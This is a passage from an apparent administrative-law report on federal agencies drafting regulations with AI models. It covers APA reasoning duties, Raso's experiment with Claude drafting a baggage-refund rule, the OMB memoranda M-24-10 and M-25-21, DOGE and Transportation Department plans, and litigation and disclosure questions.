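Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, think the APA is "plausibly read" to require more. It lets an agency adopt a rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", so the agency must consider that matter before it explains itself. The Supreme Court has also said that agencies must examine the data and base decisions on the relevant factors. Ascher and Lewis infer that an agency that approves a model's choice without scrutiny has abandoned its duties to deliberate and explain, even if the text looks good.

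They add a requirement that applies whether the reasoning comes from a person or an AI. Courts already make agencies justify the mathematical models behind their rules, including the models' assumptions and limits. An agency that relies on a language model should likewise have to explain how it chose the model, prompted it and checked the results. In an older case about computer models, the federal appeals court in Washington insisted that responsibility for policy stay "with the agency rather than the computer".

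They are less sure about bias. Courts can disqualify an official whose mind is "unalterably closed", but Ascher and Lewis know of no challenger who has met that standard. They suggest AI might change this, since a prompt can make a model incapable of questioning its premises.

Their standards are much less demanding than Dooling's. They describe substantive human involvement as a minimum, mainly target rubber-stamping, and defer the question of more careful uses of AI. A court could adopt everything they propose and still let an agency publish a preamble that a model drafted and staff thoroughly revised, which Dooling would call a breach. The word "consideration" supports her to the extent that it requires thought, but it does not obviously require the people doing the thinking to write the first draft too.

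Courts may have few chances to decide this question unless agencies disclose their use of AI. Aida would require agencies to disclose that use, and perhaps the models and prompts too. ACUS's *Contractors in Rulemaking* already recommends, similarly, that agencies generally disclose the role and identity of contractors whose work on a particular rule is close to an inherently governmental function.

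### An early test, and better models

Dooling also wrote, in 2026, that AI systems "are not capable of making values-laden policy decisions". The most direct early evidence comes from Connor Raso's *AI-Generated Regulation* (2025). Raso gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a 2021 Transportation Department proposal on refunding fees for late baggage, together with the substantive comments, and asked it for a final rule. Of about 29 comments, 14 came from airlines and four from consumer groups. He then repeated the exercise with only four comments, two from airline associations and two from the consumer side.

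| | Department's proposal | Department's final rule | Claude, all comments | Claude, four comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund due after a domestic flight | 12 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| Refund due after an international flight | 25 hours | 15 or 30 hours, depending on flight length | 30 hours | 15 hours |
| Clock starts | On arrival | On arrival | When the passenger reports the bag missing | On arrival |
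| Notice that the bag is ready for pickup at the airport stops the clock | Yes | No | Yes | No |

When Claude had all the comments, every important change it recommended favored the airlines. Raso concluded that the model was probably responding to how many commenters held a view, not how well they argued for it. He also found its explanations so thin that the draft would have saved staff little time. Its summaries of the comments were better and generally caught the main points.

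The experiment was small. Raso reports one draft for each set of comments, though a model can answer the same request differently each time. Removing most of the airlines' letters also removed any arguments found only in those letters, so the number of comments may not explain the whole difference. The department's own rule is also a debatable standard for judging the drafts, since reasonable people could prefer a longer deadline.

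The draft illustrates Dooling's point about editing. Claude started the clock at the passenger's report and explained that this would give airlines the information they need to begin looking for the bag. That sounds like a technical detail, and a tired reviewer could easily approve it without noticing that a passenger who reports a bag three hours after landing would lose three hours.

Raso's test is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do. He used a 2024 model through a service that accepted only five files at a time, and he expected later models to improve. Newer research has concentrated on feedback and comments. *DOCKET* (2026) is a benchmark for AI-assisted policy feedback in US rulemaking, and *When Models Disagree* (2026) concerns how to evaluate models that analyze public comments. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Raso's comparison using a current model, which would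 very likely produce a less cursory draft.

If Dooling's claim about ability means that models make value judgments badly, it weakens as models improve. Aida already expects AI to surpass people at some complex predictions, such as which drugs are too dangerous to sell. Even if a model can estimate a drug's side effects better than any official, however, someone must still decide how much harm is too much, which is not a prediction. Statutes vary in how much discretion they give agencies over such choices. On the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Orbea and Froude contrast a detailed disclosure mandate with the FDA's instruction to judge what is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", and argue that broader discretion calls for greater care.

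Her claim might instead mean that a model has no standing to make these choices for the public, however well it makes them. Better models would not weaken that claim, and it would become part of her argument about duty. Suppose a model drafts a preamble for the braking standard that answers every significant comment and would survive any lawsuit, and officials sign it after a quick look. Under Dooling's theory, they have still breached their duty because nobody at the department worked out the reasons for the standard.

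Dooling defends the duty largely on the ground that writing exposes mistakes, but if a machine came to expose more of them, that defense would favor the machine. Aida accepts this consequence. She thinks that if AI helps determine the substance of rules, the APA's procedures should change too, perhaps to require benchmark tests or a review of the code by computer scientists. Dooling instead writes of what agencies "owe the public", which suggests that people who must obey a rule are entitled to reasons from other people. Her question about what is lost when no human signs a speeding fine suggests the same. A full answer to that question would justify the duty even if AI wrote better drafts.

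## White House guidance and agencies' use of AI in rulemaking

An agency that drafts rules with AI faces White House oversight well before court review. Since 2024, OMB has required agencies to manage the risks of the AI they use, but its two main memoranda on the subject do not list rule drafting among the risky uses. Meanwhile, agencies have started using AI to draft rules.

### The order and the two memoranda

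Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), set out President Biden's policy on AI across the whole economy. One of its eight principles was that the government should manage the risks of its own AI. The order directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB did so in March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo usually cited by its number, M-24-10. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces how the principle became a set of binding instructions.

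M-24-10 had two risk categories. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as a principal basis for a decision about a specific person or organization, with a significant effect on their civil rights, opportunities or access to government services. It was "safety-impacting" if the output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. An agency using either kind had to test it in realistic conditions, write an impact assessment, get a review from someone who had not helped develop it, train its operators and keep monitoring it. An agency that could not comply generally had to stop using the AI. Each agency also had to name a chief AI officer. At least 57 had done so by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025).

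President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The revocation did not cancel the memo, which also rested on two statutes, but a second Trump order gave OMB 60 days to revise it. On April 3, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
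| Uses that need safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight | Required | Required |
| Chief AI officer and yearly public list of AI uses | Required | Required |
| Notice to individuals after an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting uses | Dropped |
| Choice of a human instead of the AI | Required for rights-impacting uses, where practicable | Dropped |
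| Small pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them |
| Deadline for the safeguards | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

The White House said in a fact sheet that the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Friedler and Selbst were more struck by how much had survived, and Brookings agreed. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo while working at the White House, so she might be inclined to see its influence, but the texts support her, since they keep the same definition of AI and the basic rule that an agency must stop using risky AI that does not meet the minimum practices.

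The largest cuts concerned discrimination and individual rights. M-25-21 drops the words "equity" and "bias" and mainly addresses discrimination that is already illegal. These cuts matter a great deal to someone whose benefits application an algorithm rejects, but less for rulemaking, because M-24-10 never entitled a truck maker facing a general standard to individual notice.

M-25-21 also changed the tone of the guidance, calling for a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and telling agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles to AI. ProPublica reviewed the memo, Trump's 2025 orders on AI and the administration's AI Action Plan, and found that none of them explicitly called for using AI to write rules. In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists still described M-25-21 as the guidance that had replaced Biden's, and called its model more flexible and "agency-driven".

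### OIRA's power over rules about AI

Both memoranda exclude rules about how private companies use AI, but OIRA can review those rules. A rule on how banks must test lending software would very likely count as significant because of its novelty, so White House offices could press for changes before the public saw it. Review was extended to independent agencies in 2025, so the same is now true of a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on brokers' use of chatbots. The White House can therefore soften, toughen or delay AI regulation one rule at a time, without a new statute. But because OIRA reviews rules that agencies have already drafted, review is better suited to changing or stopping AI rules than to starting them.

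Dooling does not seem to have published anything on the two memoranda or on this use of OIRA review.

Friedler and Selbst note that the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer led the work on the 2024 memo. That office is part of OMB, as is OIRA, but the two are separate. An OIRA analyst who receives a draft braking standard has no obvious occasion to ask whether the department tested the model that wrote it.

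### Would the memoranda cover a braking standard?

If the Transportation Department drafted its truck braking standard with Gemini, whether the memoranda applied would be a matter of interpretation. The interpretation that follows is this report's, not OMB's or Dooling's.

Under M-24-10, the use would probably not have been rights-impacting, because that category covered decisions about a specific individual or entity, and a standard binds every truck maker. It could well have been safety-impacting, because bad brakes kill people, but that depends on whether Gemini's output is "a principal basis" for the decision. It probably is if the department takes the stopping distance, or the argument for it, from Gemini's draft, but probably not if engineers choose the distance and Gemini only writes up their reasons.

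M-25-21 leads to a similar conclusion. Its "high-impact" category includes AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with a binding or significant effect on human health and safety. A use can qualify with or without human oversight, so the department could not avoid the category simply by promising that staff will check the draft.

The department would make the first judgment itself, though. OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, and an official who disagrees about a listed use has to explain why in writing to the chief AI officer. The list includes the design and testing of equipment that would endanger people if it failed, which comes close to a braking standard, but it does not mention writing rules. An official could therefore decide that Gemini is only a drafting aid without having to explain that decision in writing. The department could also seek an exemption by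 calling its first few AI-drafted rules a pilot. Affected people are supposed to be able to opt out of a pilot, and nobody can opt out of a braking standard, but the department could probably still claim the exemption because the opt-out is required only "when possible".

Full compliance with the White House guidance would not answer Dooling's objection. The department could test Gemini on old dockets, complete the impact assessment, have an uninvolved employee review the assessment and train its lawyers to catch errors. These steps resemble Ascher's recommendations and would make the tool more reliable, but Dooling's objection concerns who works out the reasons for each rule. The required human oversight would not answer it either, because it amounts to keeping a human in the loop.

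In both memoranda, OMB lists one risk factor that comes closer to Dooling's view: using AI where people reasonably expect that a human "is or should be primarily responsible" for the decision. Truck drivers may well expect a human to be primarily responsible for a safety rule. But OMB treats such use of AI as a risk to manage, while Dooling thinks the law forbids agencies to hand over the reasoning at all.

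### The plans for faster rulemaking

DOGE had the most ambitious plan. Its slides, dated July 1, 2025, proposed running about 200,000 federal regulations through an AI tool and eliminating half of them by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration, according to a Washington Post report excerpted on the Consumer Law & Policy Blog. The tool would look for rules that the law no longer requires. The Daily Beast reports that DOGE expected AI to cut human work hours by 93%. The slides described the writing as "automated," with attorneys editing the result.

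At half an hour of lawyers' time per document, a figure Dooling criticized, the plan could look feasible. If each of 100,000 regulations needed one proposed and one final rule, lawyers would spend 100,000 hours on them, or about a year's work for 50 people. DOGE put the savings in compliance costs at about $1.5 trillion a year, according to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*. The reported figures leave out the rules' benefits. A braking standard, for example, costs truck makers money but also prevents crashes, and somebody has to weigh the two before repealing it. A White House spokesperson said the administration was exploring "all options" for speeding up repeals, according to E&E News' *Trump team eyes deep reg cuts with help from AI*.

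The Transportation Department's plan was smaller but further along. At a demonstration of Gemini in December 2025, the presenter told more than 100 employees that it could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations, according to some who later spoke to ProPublica. At a meeting the next month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a rule should go from idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, with Gemini needing no more than 20 minutes for its part. "We want good enough," he said, and added, "We're flooding the zone." By then the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published, according to an employee briefed on the matter.

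One employee recalled the presenter calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad". Dooling thinks almost the opposite, and the preamble is the part she most wants people, rather than AI, to write. When someone in the audience suggested a topic, Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, with a preamble but apparently without the regulatory text, which is the part that would be binding.

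The presentation also exposed a weakness in OMB's safeguards. Under M-25-21, as under M-24-10, an agency's chief AI officer promotes AI within the agency but also certifies pilots and decides whether to waive safeguards. Three attendees believed the presenter was the department's acting chief AI officer. Mike Horton, who previously held the post, was much less keen on the plan and compared it to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking".

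A better argument for speed than "flooding the zone" is that companies must keep obeying an obsolete rule while an agency spends a year repealing it, and that slow drafting delays good safety rules as well as bad ones. Senator Jon Husted cites Ohio, where he led an effort to clean up the state code using an AI tool. Senator Husted's office (2025) put the estimated savings from correcting outdated provisions at $44 million and 58,000 hours of state employees' time over ten years. His federal bill would have AI look for redundant or outdated rules every year and give officials an expedited timeline for deciding whether to repeal them, according to Government Executive. Dooling accepts software that finds candidates for repeal, so she would probably worry more about the expedited timeline.

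Staff shortages strengthen the case for using AI to write rules faster, but they also make doing so more dangerous. The Transportation Department had about 57,000 employees when Trump took office again and has since shrunk by almost 4,000, including over 100 attorneys, according to ProPublica. The remaining staff could use the help, but fewer of them are left to notice when Gemini gets a statute wrong. This looks like the start of the doom loop that Dooling and Potter described, with software in place of contractors.

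In July 2025, Dooling said of the argument for speed that "you can wrap yourself up in a rhetoric of efficiency on this," but that people who know the regulatory process would be nervous because agencies have a legal duty to make reasoned decisions. She called having a human in the loop "really, really weak sauce" for some tasks. She was less critical of the Gemini plan itself and thought a skeptical trial made sense. By contrast, an official at the department's transit agency told a conference in January 2026 that many people see humans as a "choke point" that slows AI down, and predicted that humans would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions".

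It is unclear how far the practice has spread. In January 2026, four of the administration's top technology officials told ProPublica they knew of no plans to use AI in rulemaking at other agencies, and one thought the department's talk of leading the way was "very much a marketing thing". According to Legal Theory Blog, Dooling had written by September that AI-written regulation was "no longer hypothetical".

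### Court challenges and disclosure

In May 2026, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, blocked the National Endowment for the Humanities from terminating roughly $100 million in humanities grants that DOGE staff had sorted with ChatGPT, and sharply criticized how DOGE had used the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). She found that the government's actions were unconstitutional and that DOGE officials had no authority to direct them. Both findings could apply to cuts that people had chosen without AI, and ending a grant is not rulemaking, so the case is only a loose guide to how a court would treat an AI-written preamble to a rule.

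Former federal officials expect such challenges and warned that courts may overturn actions associated with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). At a panel in July 2026, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute said that advanced systems are a "black box", which could make it hard for a judge to tell whether an agency had reasoned properly, Government Executive reported. But judges also rarely examine an official's private thinking, and they mostly review the agency's written reasons. A model's opacity matters more if the agency cannot explain why it trusted the output.

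Challengers may also ask who shaped the model. A former member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission imagined one asking, "Was that an industry-funded AI or what?" J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen worries about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company. Critics say Grok tends to share Musk's opinions. Trump ordered agencies in 2025 to buy "ideologically neutral" AI, but a court could not learn from that order which model wrote a particular rule.

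All these challenges depend on knowing that the agency used AI. The public learned that ChatGPT had been used on the humanities grants only because of the lawsuit over them. In June 2025, the legal group Democracy Forward sued for records of the administration's use of AI, including any use to rewrite or repeal regulations. Such suits take time, but a truck maker usually has to decide fairly soon whether to challenge a rule.

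White House guidance does little to help the public learn whether an agency used AI to write a particular rule. Agencies' public lists of AI uses had more than 2,000 entries in 2024, but the lists cover uses, not individual rules. An entry for "drafting assistance" would not show whether Gemini wrote a braking standard. Executive Order 14110 had promised labels that would let Americans tell when content came from AI, and the memo M-24-10 encouraged agencies buying generative AI to seek a way to identify its output as AI-generated. The procurement section of M-25-21 has no similar provision.

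For disclosure to be useful, an agency would have to say which parts a model drafted and what staff did with them. Dooling grants that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately assist with rulemaking. A bare statement that an agency "used AI" would soon appear in every preamble, whether the agency had used it to check spelling or to write the entire argument.

OMB could now ask agencies for a short account of who or what wrote the preamble. This would add little to the paperwork they already send OIRA with each significant draft, and it would become public with the rest of the review record. It would also give challengers the evidence they lack, so agencies will probably resist it.
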